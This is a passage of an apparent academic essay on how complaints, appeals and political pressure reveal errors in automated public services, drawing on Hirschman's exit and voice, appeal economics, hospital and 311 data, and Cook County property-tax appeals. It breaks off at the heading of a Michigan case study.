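# Citizen complaint, appeal and political feedback as error correction in automated public services

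## Exit, voice and people who cannot leave a public service

Public institutions get individual cases wrong. A tax office counts the same income twice, a benefits agency stops a payment that it owes, or a court sends papers to an old address and then rules against someone who never saw them. The people affected can complain, appeal, or go to a politician or a newspaper. Most do so because they want their money back or their case reopened, but their protests may also give officials an error signal, meaning information that a decision or rule is wrong when nothing in the institution's own files shows it.

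Many tax offices, agencies and courts now let software decide cases, and some use AI to answer the people who write or call. It is unclear whether errors in these systems still produce signals, and whether those signals reach anyone who can act on them. This matters most where people cannot leave. A restaurant that cooks badly loses diners, and the owner sees the loss in the accounts. Someone claiming a disability payment cannot take the claim to a rival agency. She is a captive user, a person with no practical alternative to dealing with an institution.

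### Hirschman and the Nigerian railways

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman began with a puzzle he had met in Nigeria. The state railway was losing traffic to trucks, even on hauls that ought to have suited rail, such as carrying peanuts some 800 miles from the north to the ports. The railway kept performing badly even though competition should have forced it to improve.

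Hirschman's explanation was that shippers who cared about good service had switched to trucks and no longer had a reason to complain about the railway. Their departure reduced the railway's revenue, but its managers could count on the national treasury to cover the loss. An angry public with no other way to ship its goods might have pushed the managers to improve the service, but because of the trucks, no such public existed.

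Hirschman distinguished two ways in which an organisation finds out that it is failing. Exit means switching to another provider or doing without the service. Voice means any attempt to change an unsatisfactory state of affairs from within, by complaint, appeal, protest or vote. Exit takes little effort but gives managers little idea of what went wrong, whereas voice takes more effort and usually comes with a reason.

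Hirschman assumed that every organisation's performance sometimes slips, often for accidental reasons, and he asked whether exit or voice would alert managers while they could still repair the damage. He thought exit could do this only if a firm had a mixture of alert and inert customers. The alert ones warn the firm by leaving, while the inert ones stay and keep it in business as it recovers.

Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that makes people try voice before leaving. Critics have found it the weakest part of the scheme, and the political theorist Brian Barry called it an equation filler in 1974. Barry also objected, more usefully, that leaving and speaking up are separate decisions, so a person can complain and leave, or stay and say nothing. A user who cannot leave decides only whether to speak up, and can always stay silent.

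The Nigerian railway is an example of what Hirschman called the lazy monopoly. Economists usually worry about monopolists that exploit their customers for profit. A lazy monopolist would rather avoid effort, and a little competition helps it do so, since competition "comforts and bolsters it by unburdening it of its more troublesome customers". Public schools were another of his examples. The parents who notice a decline in teaching soonest, and who could explain the problem to the head teacher, also tend to be the ones who will pay for a private school. When they leave, the school loses some of its pupils and nearly all of its informed critics. Hirschman concluded that it could be better for the school if nobody could leave than if only some people could. He returned to the unfairness of monopolies that only some people can leave in Hirschman (1978), *Exit, Voice, and the State*, where he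 pointed out that differences in income and wealth give people very unequal abilities to leave.

A benefits agency is an odder case than a school because exit from it can look like good news. Losing customers hurts a firm, which alerts it to a problem. But when a claimant gives up on a payment she is legally entitled to, the agency's spending and caseload fall. Nobody will find out that the agency wrongly drove her away unless somebody reports it.

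Hirschman argued that voice becomes more important as opportunities for exit shrink. In monopolies that people cannot leave at all, such as the family, the state and the church, voice "must carry the whole burden of alerting management to its failings". He saw danger in too much protest as well as too little, because discontented people can harass an organisation so much that their protests hinder its recovery. He considered this unlikely between a firm and its customers but quite possible in politics.

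### Three kinds of voice

Suppose a woman works part time and claims a benefit that shrinks as her earnings rise. Her employer pays her every four weeks, so once a year two paydays fall in the same calendar month. The agency's software counts both wages as that month's income and cuts her payment to almost nothing. She can respond in three ways without leaving the service.

She can make a complaint, which means telling an institution, or a body that oversees it, that the institution has done something badly. She might complain that she spent two hours on hold and that nobody could tell her how the software had arrived at the figure. Her complaint concerns how the agency treated her, and even if the agency upholds it and apologises, her payment may not change.

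She can appeal, which means formally asking for this particular decision to be reviewed and changed. If the reviewer agrees that the decision was wrong and reverses it, she gets her money for that month.

Political feedback is pressure on the people who set policy, through consultations, letters to representatives, protest, the press and elections. She might write to her member of parliament that the rule about calendar months makes no sense for anyone on a four-weekly wage. If ministers rewrite the rule, every claimant in her position benefits, including those who never noticed the shortfall. Systemic correction means changing the rule or system that produced an error, rather than repairing one person's case. A successful appeal does not always lead to it. The same software will make the same mistake next year for her and thousands of others unless someone traces the error to the rule and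 changes it.

The cut in her payment is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes, or settles in practice, using fixed rules or machine learning. The calendar-month rule is simple and needs no AI. AI may be involved when she contacts the agency, if a chatbot answers her question or a program sorts and summarises her letter before an official sees it. This is AI-mediated contact, in which AI writes, answers, sorts or summarises messages between a citizen and an institution. An agency can have automated decisions without AI-mediated contact, or the reverse.

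Each way of speaking up places a burden on her. Scholars of public administration use the term administrative burden for the learning, paperwork and emotional strain of dealing with an institution. She has to learn that a calendar-month rule exists and that she may challenge its result. She then has to fill in a form, provide payslips and meet a deadline, and the emotional strain includes the worry that a challenge will bring closer scrutiny of her claim. Hirschman made a similar point in a later article, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, where he recalled that he had treated exit as generally free and voice as costly, because voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. He went on to argue that in some situations the cost turns into a benefit. That is easier to believe of marching with friends for a shared cause than of filling in a form about payslips.

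### The argument in four premises

The worry that automated institutions lose a source of correction can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Institutions with captive users have relied on voice to find their errors.
2. Automation reduces the amount of voice, or the information in it.
3. Officials do not hear the voice that remains, or do not act on it.
4. No other source supplies the missing information.

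If all four hold, errors last longer than they used to and accumulate, because new ones arrive faster than anybody removes the old.

The premises are separate claims, though they are often confused. The claim that an institution relies on voice has to come first, because one that never learned much from its users loses little error correction, however badly its chatbot treats them. The claim that the amount of voice falls can be wrong because citizens now have AI too. A surge of AI-written requests that strains a service, which some writers call agentic flooding, leaves an agency with more messages and possibly less information. The third premise covers people who did speak and got nowhere, often because of an accountability sink, an arrangement that stops their response from reaching anyone who could change the decision. The last premise, that nothing else corrects the errors, may fail because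 auditors, statisticians and courts may find errors that no user has mentioned. If they do so reliably, the people concerned would still be worse off without voice, but errors would not accumulate.

### Does voice need the threat of exit?

Hirschman held that people who cannot leave a service must rely on voice alone, which seems to support the claim about reliance. But he also argued that the possibility of leaving makes people less willing to speak and more effective when they do, because managers listen to someone who might go. Captive users therefore have a strong reason to complain but little leverage. Later writers have mostly focused on either the willingness to speak or its effectiveness.

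The best-known argument that voice is weak without exit is a game that the political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder published in 2017. *Taking Voice Seriously*, an essay that looks back on Hirschman's book after fifty years, sets out the game but disagrees with its conclusion. In the game, the government takes something from a citizen that is worth *b* to both of them. She can leave at a cost *c*, protest at some smaller cost, or accept the loss. Keeping her is worth *L* to the government. It gives way only if *L* is greater than *b*, so that it needs her more than it wants the money, and *c* is less than *b*, so that her threat to leave is believable. Clark, Golder and Golder's example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market and enjoyed low taxes on invested capital even under Social Democratic governments, without having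 to protest.

The part-time worker with the shrinking benefit meets neither condition. She cannot leave, so *c* is effectively infinite, and the agency would lose nothing if she did. Protest takes effort and has no prospect of success, so in this game she keeps quiet. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach treats voice as a say in policy that takes effort to exercise and earns members a share of the gain from preventing exit. Where nobody could have left, there is no such gain to share.

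The reply in *Taking Voice Seriously* disputes two assumptions of the Clark and Golder game, that whatever the citizen wins the government loses and that the government already knows everything relevant. If the second assumption is dropped, protest becomes useful to the government. The essay borrows a story about a dictator who wonders whether he can safely multiply the price of water by five. A sensible dictator doubles it first and watches. People cannot do without water and cannot buy it elsewhere, so they start to organise early, and he learns where to stop well before anyone overthrows him. The essay also cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage, which found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils, and so make it easier for people to speak up, where they had trouble working out how much tax the land could bear.

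Large groups rarely act together, since each member can leave the effort to the others. According to the essay, protest often starts after a sudden loss that nobody can escape, or through dense ties among people who have lived and worked side by side for a long time. Both are more common where leaving is hard. Responsiveness should therefore be high when leaving is very easy, lower when it is possible but difficult, and higher again as it becomes impossible. This prediction comes from theory, with no data behind it, and the essay ends with a call for experiments.

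Hirschman's 1978 article offers distant support. It collects anthropologists' accounts of small societies, including the Nambikuara of central Brazil, in which families unhappy with a chief joined another band. This habit reinforced itself, and political ways of settling disputes stayed limited where people could always leave.

The two camps are partly talking about different things. Clark and the Golders model a government that has deliberately taken something and wants to keep it, while the essay describes governments that lack information and want it. An error can fit either description. If an agency's software misreads a date of birth, underpaying some people and overpaying others, officials have no stake in the mistake and may well be grateful to whoever spots it, even someone who cannot leave the service. If the mistake saves money, as with the calendar-month rule, the agency gains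 from not hearing about it, and people's inability to threaten to leave starts to matter. So one would expect voice without exit to correct embarrassing or useless errors fairly well, and profitable ones badly.

### What surveys and an experiment found

Researchers can measure whether captive users speak up at all. *The Three Exit, Three Voice and Loyalty Framework* (Dowding and John, 2008) subdivides Hirschman's terms to test them on local services. Its three forms of exit are moving to another area, going from a public to a private provider, and switching between public providers. Its three forms of voice are private complaint, voting and collective action. The framework does not list appeals separately, and voting and collective action are both political feedback, so the study covers complaint and politics more than formal review.

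The data came from an online panel. According to the archive record, *Exit and voice as a means of enhancing service delivery*, the researchers asked a representative group of 4,000 internet users about their satisfaction with services, use of private services, other opportunities to exit, ties to the local community and political participation, then repeated the questions a year later. The panel ran for five years and became the basis of the book *Exits, Voices and Social Investment* (2012).

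In the first round, dissatisfied people were more likely than others to complain, to vote and to take part in collective action, but dissatisfaction had only a weak connection with moving house. Moving to a better-run town, the form of exit economists like to imagine, therefore played little part for most people. The result most relevant to users who cannot leave a service comes from *Voice and choice in health care in England*, which draws on all five years. Dowding and John found that people who were unhappy with the National Health Service were more likely both to complain and to plan on going private, and that those who could not go private were likely to complain.

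That is roughly what Hirschman predicted, but it is a correlation. People who cannot afford private medicine differ from those who can in many other ways. They may be sicker, use the health service more and have more to complain about. A panel of internet users in the 2000s would also have missed many of the people with the fewest ways to complain. *The Exit of Residential Mobility or the Voice of Political Action?* (2003), a study of residential communities, similarly found that residents who depended more on their community preferred voice, while those who depended on it less preferred to leave.

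People who cannot leave a service may differ from those who can, and an experiment can deal with this problem by assigning captivity at random. *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model* (James and John, 2021) did this with a hypothetical scenario, presented in July 2018 to 1,528 adults in the United Kingdom. Everyone read about a general practice (a family doctor's surgery) that had been outstanding but had declined sharply, as an independent inspector confirmed. A third read that there was no other practice within five miles, a third that there was one, and a third that there were four. All participants then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to complain, alone or with other patients, and how much good they thought it would do.

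In James and John's experiment, the number of alternatives made no significant difference to individual or collective voice, or to how effective people expected their voice to be, and loyalty did not change this. These results fit neither camp's prediction. If captivity provokes people, complaint should have been highest with no alternative and fallen as alternatives were added. If complaint needs some threat of leaving behind it, it should have been low with no alternative, highest with one, and lower again with four.

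With about 500 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations. That is about half a point on the scale if answers about voice varied as much as answers about satisfaction. The null result therefore makes a large effect of captivity unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. The setting limits the result more than the sample does. Participants imagined a surgery with no rival nearby while knowing what choice they had in real life, and respondents in London, where practices are closer together, seemed to react more to the scenario. The practices also receive a payment for each patient, which gives them a motive to keep people that a benefits agency lacks. The hypotheses were publicly registered in September 2018, about two months after the survey closed, so the registration gives less protection than usual against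 fitting theories to the results, though this matters less for a null finding than for a striking one.

In the second half of the experiment, James and John told a random half of the participants that the practice had replied to patients, admitted the decline and promised to do better. They told the rest that it had not replied. Being told of a reply raised satisfaction by 3.30 points out of 10, a very large effect, and lowered the intention to leave by 1.13 points among people who had an alternative practice. Dowding and John had already found in their panel study that people who get no response are less satisfied and more willing to leave.

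The authors read this as advice to managers to respond. But nothing in the scenario showed that the surgery had improved; the participants felt better because of an admission and a promise. AI-mediated contact makes it possible for an institution to produce courteous replies at almost no cost, so it could calm its users without correcting anything. The experiment did not measure whether satisfied people stop complaining, so this remains a guess, but it is a reason to be careful about using satisfaction scores as evidence that a service has fixed its mistakes.

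On the evidence so far, people who cannot leave a public service do speak up. The English panel suggests that being unable to leave makes them somewhat more likely to do so, while the experiment suggests that it makes little difference. Neither supports the prediction that they stay silent because they cannot threaten to leave. But surveys of citizens provide only part of the evidence that the premise about reliance needs. They show that people complain, or would, but not whether officials found their errors through those complaints.

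Users who cannot threaten to leave need some other way to make an agency respond, and the three kinds of voice probably differ in how much pressure they bring. An appeal has legal force, since a tribunal can order an agency to pay a claimant whether or not the agency wants to keep her. Political feedback is backed by elections, though a single claimant with an unusual pay cycle can sway few votes. An ordinary complaint has very little force unless an ombudsman or some other overseer takes it up, and Clark and the Golders' pessimism fits complaints best. The claim that institutions have relied on voice is therefore most plausible for appeals, which also have the advantage that tribunals count them and record who was right.

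## What complaints and appeals reveal about an institution's errors

An agency can look for its own mistakes by checking every decision twice, which roughly doubles the work, or by reviewing only the decisions that people appeal. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) makes an economic case for relying on appeals. The person who loses a decision often knows something the institution does not, such as what she earned in March or that she never lived at the address on file. If people with good grounds appeal and others don't, reviewers see a small set of cases in which errors are common. Spending more on getting first decisions right costs money on every case, including the many that would have been correct anyway.

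### How cost sorts the appeals

The argument depends on the right people appealing, and in Shavell's model, which he restated a year later in his *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996), that depends on what an appeal costs. An appeal is worth more to someone whose decision was wrong, because reviewers will usually side with her. As an invented example, suppose an agency refuses a payment of £1,000, and that claimants win 80% of appeals if the refusal was wrong and 5% if it was correct. An appeal is then worth £800 to a wrongly refused claimant and £50 to a correctly refused one. If the time and effort of appealing cost each of them £200, only the wrongly refused claimant appeals. If the cost drops to £10, both appeal, and Shavell's remedy is a fee that brings the total back to between £50 and £800. If the cost rises to £1,000, neither appeals,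 and the remedy is a subsidy.

Real people differ more than the people in this model. Two hundred pounds' worth of trouble is more likely to stop a claimant who is ill or has no savings than an accountant, and many people misjudge whether the agency got their case wrong. Shavell treated both as complications of the basic model. They matter a great deal for a benefits agency because a fee high enough to discourage the accountant's hopeless appeal would also discourage many claimants with good ones.

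In *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*, Edward Schwartz objected that the judges in Shavell's model ignore the obvious evidence that someone chose to appeal. If only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this could grant every appeal without reading it. Once people realized this, everyone would appeal, and the choice to appeal would no longer show who had been wronged. Shavell answered that the law teachers he had asked thought it unseemly for a judge to cite the mere fact of an appeal as a reason for a ruling. That may hold for human judges, but a program trained on past rulings could learn to treat an appeal as evidence of error without anyone intending it.

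The possibility of appeal can also prevent errors. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, pointed out that judges who expect a higher court to reverse a bad ruling will avoid making it, so a low number of appeals can be a sign of few errors. This works only if the decision-maker minds being reversed. Software does not, so the prospect of reversal has to influence the people who write and run it, and it can do that only if someone sends them the results of appeals.

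Political scientists came to a similar view of legislatures. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that the US Congress isn't neglecting the agencies it creates, though it seems to put little effort into inspecting them. They called direct inspection of a sample of an agency's work a police patrol. Under the alternative, a fire alarm, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to find out what an agency is doing, object and seek a remedy, and responds when somebody complains. Bawn, in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, notes that Congress can also choose who gets an alarm by making the agency easier to access for the groups it wants to help. People who raise alarms are affected by the agency's decisions, so they have their own interest in what Congress hears.

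*Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2023) studies voters who rely on others to raise the alarm about politicians, and finds that much depends on whether anyone can verify the alarm. By that standard, an appeal is a better alarm than an ordinary complaint because an appeal ends in a ruling.

### Errors that nobody contests

People complain when a decision hurts them. A claimant who is overpaid £50 a month may not notice, and if she does, she has little reason to report it. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, built a model of public agencies around this asymmetry. In the model, an official decides whether to grant a benefit, the applicant knows whether the decision is correct, and a supervisor can find out only by investigating. Complaints alert the supervisor to wrongful refusals but never to wrongful approvals.

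Refusals cause trouble and approvals don't, so cautious officials approve. Prendergast's examples include police officers who avoid an arrest that might bring a complaint, and American tax auditors who became timid after oversight of their agency increased. An agency can counter this by ignoring some justified complaints, checking more of the cases in which nobody complained, and taking longer over decisions so that officials feel surer of them. In the model these are sensible policies, even though, under some assumptions about the cost of investigating, the agency ends up investigating more cases and correcting fewer mistakes. Responsiveness to complaints is therefore an unreliable measure of how well an agency is run. Prendergast (2016) goes further in *Bureaucratic Responses*, arguing that agencies will often ignore the most credible complaints because many public services have no price.

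Automation removes part of this problem, because a program applying a fixed rule does not approve a claim just to get rid of a shouting claimant. But overpaid people still keep quiet, and a fault that overpays thousands of people could run for years before an accountant finds it.

Nearly every successful appeal corrects an error against the citizen, so a record of reversals would look lopsided even if the software erred equally in both directions. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) suggests treating lopsided errors as a warning that a decision-maker may be pursuing its own interests, and as grounds for making it disclose more about its system, but reversals can't show whether the software's errors are lopsided.

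### What a count of reversals proves

Although the people who appeal are an unrepresentative group, the reversals they win set a minimum on the total number of errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), by Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, all of Meta, proves this for content moderation, where software removes posts and users can appeal. The logic carries over to other institutions that review their decisions.

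Call the number of decisions in some period *D*, the number of wrong ones *F*, and the number that reviewers reverse *R*. Nobody knows *F*. Each reversal picks out one wrong decision, and no two reversals pick out the same one. The reversed decisions are therefore a subset of the wrong ones, and

*R* ≤ *F*.

The proof does not depend on who appeals or why. If only a small group appeals, such as retired accountants, *R* will be far below *F*, but it cannot be above it. Estimating *F*, however, would require the people who appeal to resemble those who don't. The bound also holds at every moment, so an agency can use it before all the appeals are in.

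The inequality rests on four assumptions, and a public agency can break any of them.

- Every reversal belongs to one of the *D* decisions. An agency that sets this year's reversals against this year's decisions goes wrong here, because some of the reversals concern decisions from last year.
- The agency counts each reversed decision once, even if the claimant had to appeal twice.
- The reviewer works from the same evidence, rules and standard as the original decision-maker. A claimant who wins because she brings a new medical report has not shown that the first decision was wrong on the file as it stood.
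- The reviewer is right to reverse. An official who gives in out of goodwill, or by mistake, has not found an error.

The assumption about evidence is probably the hardest to meet outside content moderation, because benefit tribunals often hear evidence the agency was never given. Agarwal and colleagues allow for such cases. If a share *ε* of the reversals are not real admissions of error, then *F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*.

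In their example, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, removes a million posts, and then reverses 47,000 of the removals, or 4.7%. It has missed its target unless at least 36.2% of those reversals were undeserved (1 − 30,000/47,000), so showing a miss requires only evidence that the share is lower than that, not its exact value. This test works only if the platform sets its target in advance and without reference to appeals. European Union law requires large platforms to publish accuracy figures but does not define accuracy. A platform could define it as the share of decisions that survive appeal, and then improve its score by granting fewer appeals.

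Agarwal and colleagues have not tried the check on real records, though there would be plenty to use. They cite the European Commission's count of about 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through platforms' own complaint systems in two years, of which platforms overturned about 30%. Independent dispute bodies overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, so the platforms' reviewers had evidently upheld some wrong decisions. Upholding wrong decisions makes *R* smaller, and the inequality remains true.

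A small *R* proves very little, because errors may be rare, few people may appeal, or the reviewers may share the misunderstanding that caused the errors. Agarwal and colleagues want institutions to report such a result as "no contradiction detected", and to call it uninformative where so few decisions can be appealed that the check could not fail. They add that a fall in reversals is not an improvement by itself and needs to be explained.

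"Wrong" also means wrong by the institution's own rules. When the calendar-month rule cuts a part-time worker's payment, the software has applied the rule correctly, and a reviewer who must follow the same rule will uphold the cut. Such cases therefore add nothing to *R*, however many there are.

Agarwal and colleagues derive a matching minimum for harmful posts that the software failed to remove, using other users' reports that the platform has confirmed. Many readers might report a post, but hardly anyone sees a neighbour's overpayment, so this method would miss most of the uncontested errors that Prendergast describes.

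### Silence and overload in numbers

Prendergast notes that a supervisor learns nothing from complaints if complaining is so hard that nobody does it, or so easy that everyone who is refused does it. His model excludes both cases. A hypothetical agency can illustrate what happens as a service approaches either one.

A hypothetical agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and can review 2,000 appeals, and its reviewers always reach the right answer. In an ordinary year, 5% of its decisions (5,000) are wrong. A fifth of the people with wrong decisions appeal, as do 1% of the 95,000 people with correct ones. The agency therefore receives 1,000 + 950 = 1,950 appeals, just within its capacity, and reverses 1,000 decisions.

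Now suppose errors double to 10% and appealing becomes harder, perhaps because the agency closes its phone line, so people are only a quarter as likely to appeal. Of the 10,000 people with a wrong decision, 5% appeal, as do 0.25% of the other 90,000. The agency receives 500 + 225 = 725 appeals and reverses 500 decisions, half as many as before. A manager who assumed that a fifth of wronged people still appealed would calculate that errors had fallen to 2,500, a quarter of the true number.

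Suppose instead that errors stay at 5% but appealing becomes almost effortless, perhaps because an AI tool writes the letter. If 60% of the 5,000 wronged people and 20% of the 95,000 others appeal, the agency receives 3,000 + 19,000 = 22,000 appeals. It can still review only 2,000. If it picks them at random, an average of 13.6% (3,000/22,000) will be justified, which gives about 273 reversals.

| | Ordinary year | Silence | Overload |
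|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals | 1,950 | 725 | 22,000 |
| Appeals reviewed | 1,950 | 725 | 2,000 |
| Reversals | 1,000 | 500 | about 273 |
| Success rate of reviewed appeals | 51% | 69% | 14% |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 4,000 | 9,500 | about 4,727 |

The bound *R* ≤ *F* holds in every column, but it would not cause alarm in any of them. If the agency had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it would take more than 3,000 reversals to prove that it had broken the promise, and it can review only 2,000 appeals. With that capacity, the number of reversals can never prove an error rate above 2%, however many errors the software makes.

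In the ordinary year, a wronged person is 20 times as likely to appeal as anyone else. The ratio is the same under silence, so each appeal is as good a clue as before, but there are too few appeals. Under overload the ratio drops to 3, so each appeal is a much weaker clue. The success rate misleads in both cases. Under silence it rises to 69%, which a manager could attribute to better advice for claimants. Under overload it falls to 14%, which a manager could take as proof that people are wasting the agency's time, although three times as many justified appeals have arrived as in the ordinary year.

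Because the overloaded agency picks appeals at random, it can still estimate how many are justified. Finding 273 justified appeals among the 2,000 it reviewed implies about 3,000 among all 22,000, give or take about 300. In the ordinary year, it found only 1,000 wrong decisions, so it now knows more about its software but helps far fewer people. If it had taken the appeals in order of arrival, or read the longest letters first, the 2,000 might not have resembled the rest, and it would know only that at least 273 were justified.

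It could also sift all the appeals quickly and review only the promising ones. In *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, Shavell (2010) analysed courts that decide whether to hear an appeal. He concluded that this preliminary review is worthwhile when the chance of success is middling, and that appeals with a very low chance should get no hearing. Sifting would help more of the wronged people, provided that staff can quickly spot a justified appeal. That may be hard if an AI tool has written all 22,000 in the same competent prose.

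### How well complaints track real failures

Researchers need a separate measure of failure to test whether complaints point to real failures. English hospitals have one in the ratings of their regulator, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects each hospital and rates it Outstanding, Good, Requires improvement or Inadequate. The regulator had tried to choose where to inspect with a statistical tool built on about 150 performance indicators, but the tool's predictions were wrong more often than not.

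*Wisdom of patients* (Griffiths and Leaver, 2017) tested whether patient feedback predicted inspection ratings. The study combined ratings and comments from two patient feedback websites, Facebook and Twitter into an average score out of five for the 90 days before each of 456 inspections, then compared that score with the rating that followed. Higher scores were associated with better ratings, and one extra star was associated with odds of the worst rating about a third as high. Inspectors rated 70 of the 80 lowest-scoring hospitals, out of 262, Inadequate or Requires improvement. If the regulator had visited only those 80, 87.5% of its visits would have found a hospital with one of these ratings, compared with 72% if it had chosen hospitals at random.

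That is a useful but modest gain over chance, and it looks less important for the very worst hospitals. Inspectors rated 30 of the 262 Inadequate. The 80 with the worst feedback included 14 of these, while a random 80 would have included about nine. Inspectors who visited only the 80 with the worst feedback would have missed the other 16, a few of which had high scores. Patients were better at recognising excellence, since every Outstanding hospital had an above-average score.

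The comments that Griffiths and Leaver collected also give some idea of what patients notice. Of 1.3 million tweets, only about 21,000 were original feedback on the quality of care. In a sample that both researchers read, 518 tweets concerned care and just 13 were about safety. The study left out 87 ratings because the hospital or trust had received fewer than ten comments in the 90 days, so it can't show what a lack of comments means. The inspectors may also have listened to patients, which would make the two measures less independent than they look.

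Reviews of family doctors give a weaker test. *Online patient feedback as a measure of quality in primary care* (Boylan, Turk and colleagues, 2020) found moderate correlations between online reviews of 70 practices in Oxfordshire and two official patient surveys. This suggests that people who post reviews are not very different from other patients. But reviews and surveys both record patients' opinions, so neither would reveal a wrong diagnosis that the patient never learned about.

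Few public services carry out inspections whether or not anyone complains, so when complaints from one district are rare, officials cannot tell whether little goes wrong there or people don't report it. North American cities have this problem with their 311 services, through which residents report problems such as fallen trees and potholes. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses duplicate reports to get around this. The first report of a broken tree establishes that the problem exists, and the rate of further reports before an inspector arrives shows how quickly people in that area report problems.

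If people report a problem at random at a steady rate *λ*, the natural estimate of *λ* is the number of repeat reports divided by the total time during which people could have made them. The average wait between a problem arising and its first report is then 1/*λ*. Suppose 50 broken trees each go unrepaired for ten days after the first report and draw 100 further reports in total. Then *λ* is 100/500, or 0.2 a day, and the average tree had been broken for five days before anyone reported it.

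Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method, one that also accounts for the type and seriousness of the problem, to reports about street trees in New York and about streets and water in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition went unreported for 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the delays were 111 and 221 days. People did report serious problems faster, and they reported hazards at about three times the rate of illegal damage to trees.

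In New York, reporting was faster in denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods, and in those with more graduates or higher voter turnout. The places that were slow to report therefore also had less say at elections. Some of these associations were different in Chicago. Since crews respond to reports, slow reporting delays repairs. New York dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of their occurrence in Manhattan and within 14 in Queens, although slower inspections and repairs account for part of that gap. The number of reported problems per tree would not have revealed these differences, because it had a slightly negative relationship with reporting speed.

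The method needs several independent witnesses to the same problem, and Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs in an apartment. A wrong benefit payment is also private. A software fault is less so, because it can affect thousands of people in the same way, and Liu and colleagues mention bug reports as another possible use of their method. An agency could perhaps apply it by filing appeals under the rule or piece of code that produced the decision, so that later appeals about the same fault would count as duplicates. If the agency files appeals only under the claimant's name, it has no repeat reports to count.

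### Who appeals a property valuation

Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, provides evidence on appeals against an automated decision. The county assessor estimates the value of every home, and the owner's property tax depends on the estimate. Owners can leave this system only by selling their homes. Until 2018 the county used simple statistical models and undocumented manual adjustments, which overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid more than their share of the tax. Chicago switched to a machine-learning model in 2021. *Fairness Drift* (Meng Liu, 2026) examined 3.7 million annual valuations from 2021 to 2024 and the appeals against them.

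Owners appealed to the assessor against 13% of the valuations, and half of these appeals lowered the valuation. If one home's valuation was about 2.7 times another's, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, having appealed, 23 points more likely to win a reduction. Among homes with the same valuation, owners in a neighbourhood where everybody was Black or Hispanic were 5.4 points less likely to appeal than owners in one where nobody was. Those who did appeal were 12 points less likely to have professional help, yet they won somewhat more often and got larger reductions. Meng Liu thinks this is because owners there appeal when the overvaluation is glaring. If that is right, many owners with smaller but real overvaluations didn't appeal, although the records can't show how many.

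Yet even after the reform, the county tended to overvalue cheaper homes relative to expensive ones, though by less in Chicago than before. The owners most likely to have a genuine grievance were therefore the least likely to appeal, and an assessor who used successful appeals to find bad valuations would have spent much of the time in expensive neighbourhoods. Some of the reductions there may reflect a good agent more than a bad valuation, and Agarwal and colleagues would discount reversals of that kind.

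Richer owners win more appeals, but Meng Liu found that appeals did not undo the reform. Among homes sold between 2018 and 2022, appeals and other adjustments changed 15% of the valuations and lowered the average by 1.2%, changes too few and too small to shift the overall pattern. The reform narrowed the gap between cheap and expensive homes by the same amount whether the gap is measured before or after appeals.

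Chicago homeowners could appeal their property valuations under the old system, but cheap homes were still overvalued when the *Chicago Tribune* began the investigation that documented the problem in 2017. A new assessor took office the following year, and the office rebuilt its model. The new valuations roughly halved the bias against cheaper homes in Chicago. The order of events does not prove that the newspaper caused the reform, and nobody can check what earlier appeals might have revealed, because detailed appeal records begin only in 2021.

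## Why people stay silent about automated decisions

To contest an automated decision, the person it affects has to learn that it exists, suspect that it is wrong, and obtain the reasons and evidence behind it. Then she has to find a channel for objecting, reach somebody with the power to change the outcome, spend the time and money, and put up with the worry.

Some people drop out at each step, and the losses compound. In the ordinary year of the hypothetical agency described earlier, a fifth of the people with wrong decisions appealed. Six steps that each let through about 76.5% of people would produce that share (0.765⁶ ≈ 0.20), and removing one step would raise it only to about 26%. But one very bad step can keep appeals low even if the others work well. If a notice reaches only one person in ten, at most a tenth of those affected will appeal, however fair the tribunal is.

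Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, sorts the obstacles into five types:

- Opacity: the person does not know why the decision went against her.
- Explanation without evidence: she has a reason, such as "insufficient credit history", but no means of checking it.
- Evidence without a forum: she can show the mistake, but there is nowhere to take it.
- A forum without standards: reviewers can decide as they like.
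- Standards without remedies: she wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error and leaves it on her record.

The list covers people who already know that a decision went against them. It omits people who never hear of the decision and those who could win a challenge but can't afford to bring one.

Stewart also coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas from hiring to welfare. In 126 of them, the main obstacle was getting the evidence. Opacity was the main obstacle in only 7%. These figures are a poor guide to how common each obstacle is, because people who don't know why they were refused rarely sue. As Stewart notes, court records show only the disputes that reached a court. Evidence on people who gave up earlier has to come from elsewhere, and the two best-documented American cases are both more than ten years old.

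### Michigan: fraud findings that people never saw

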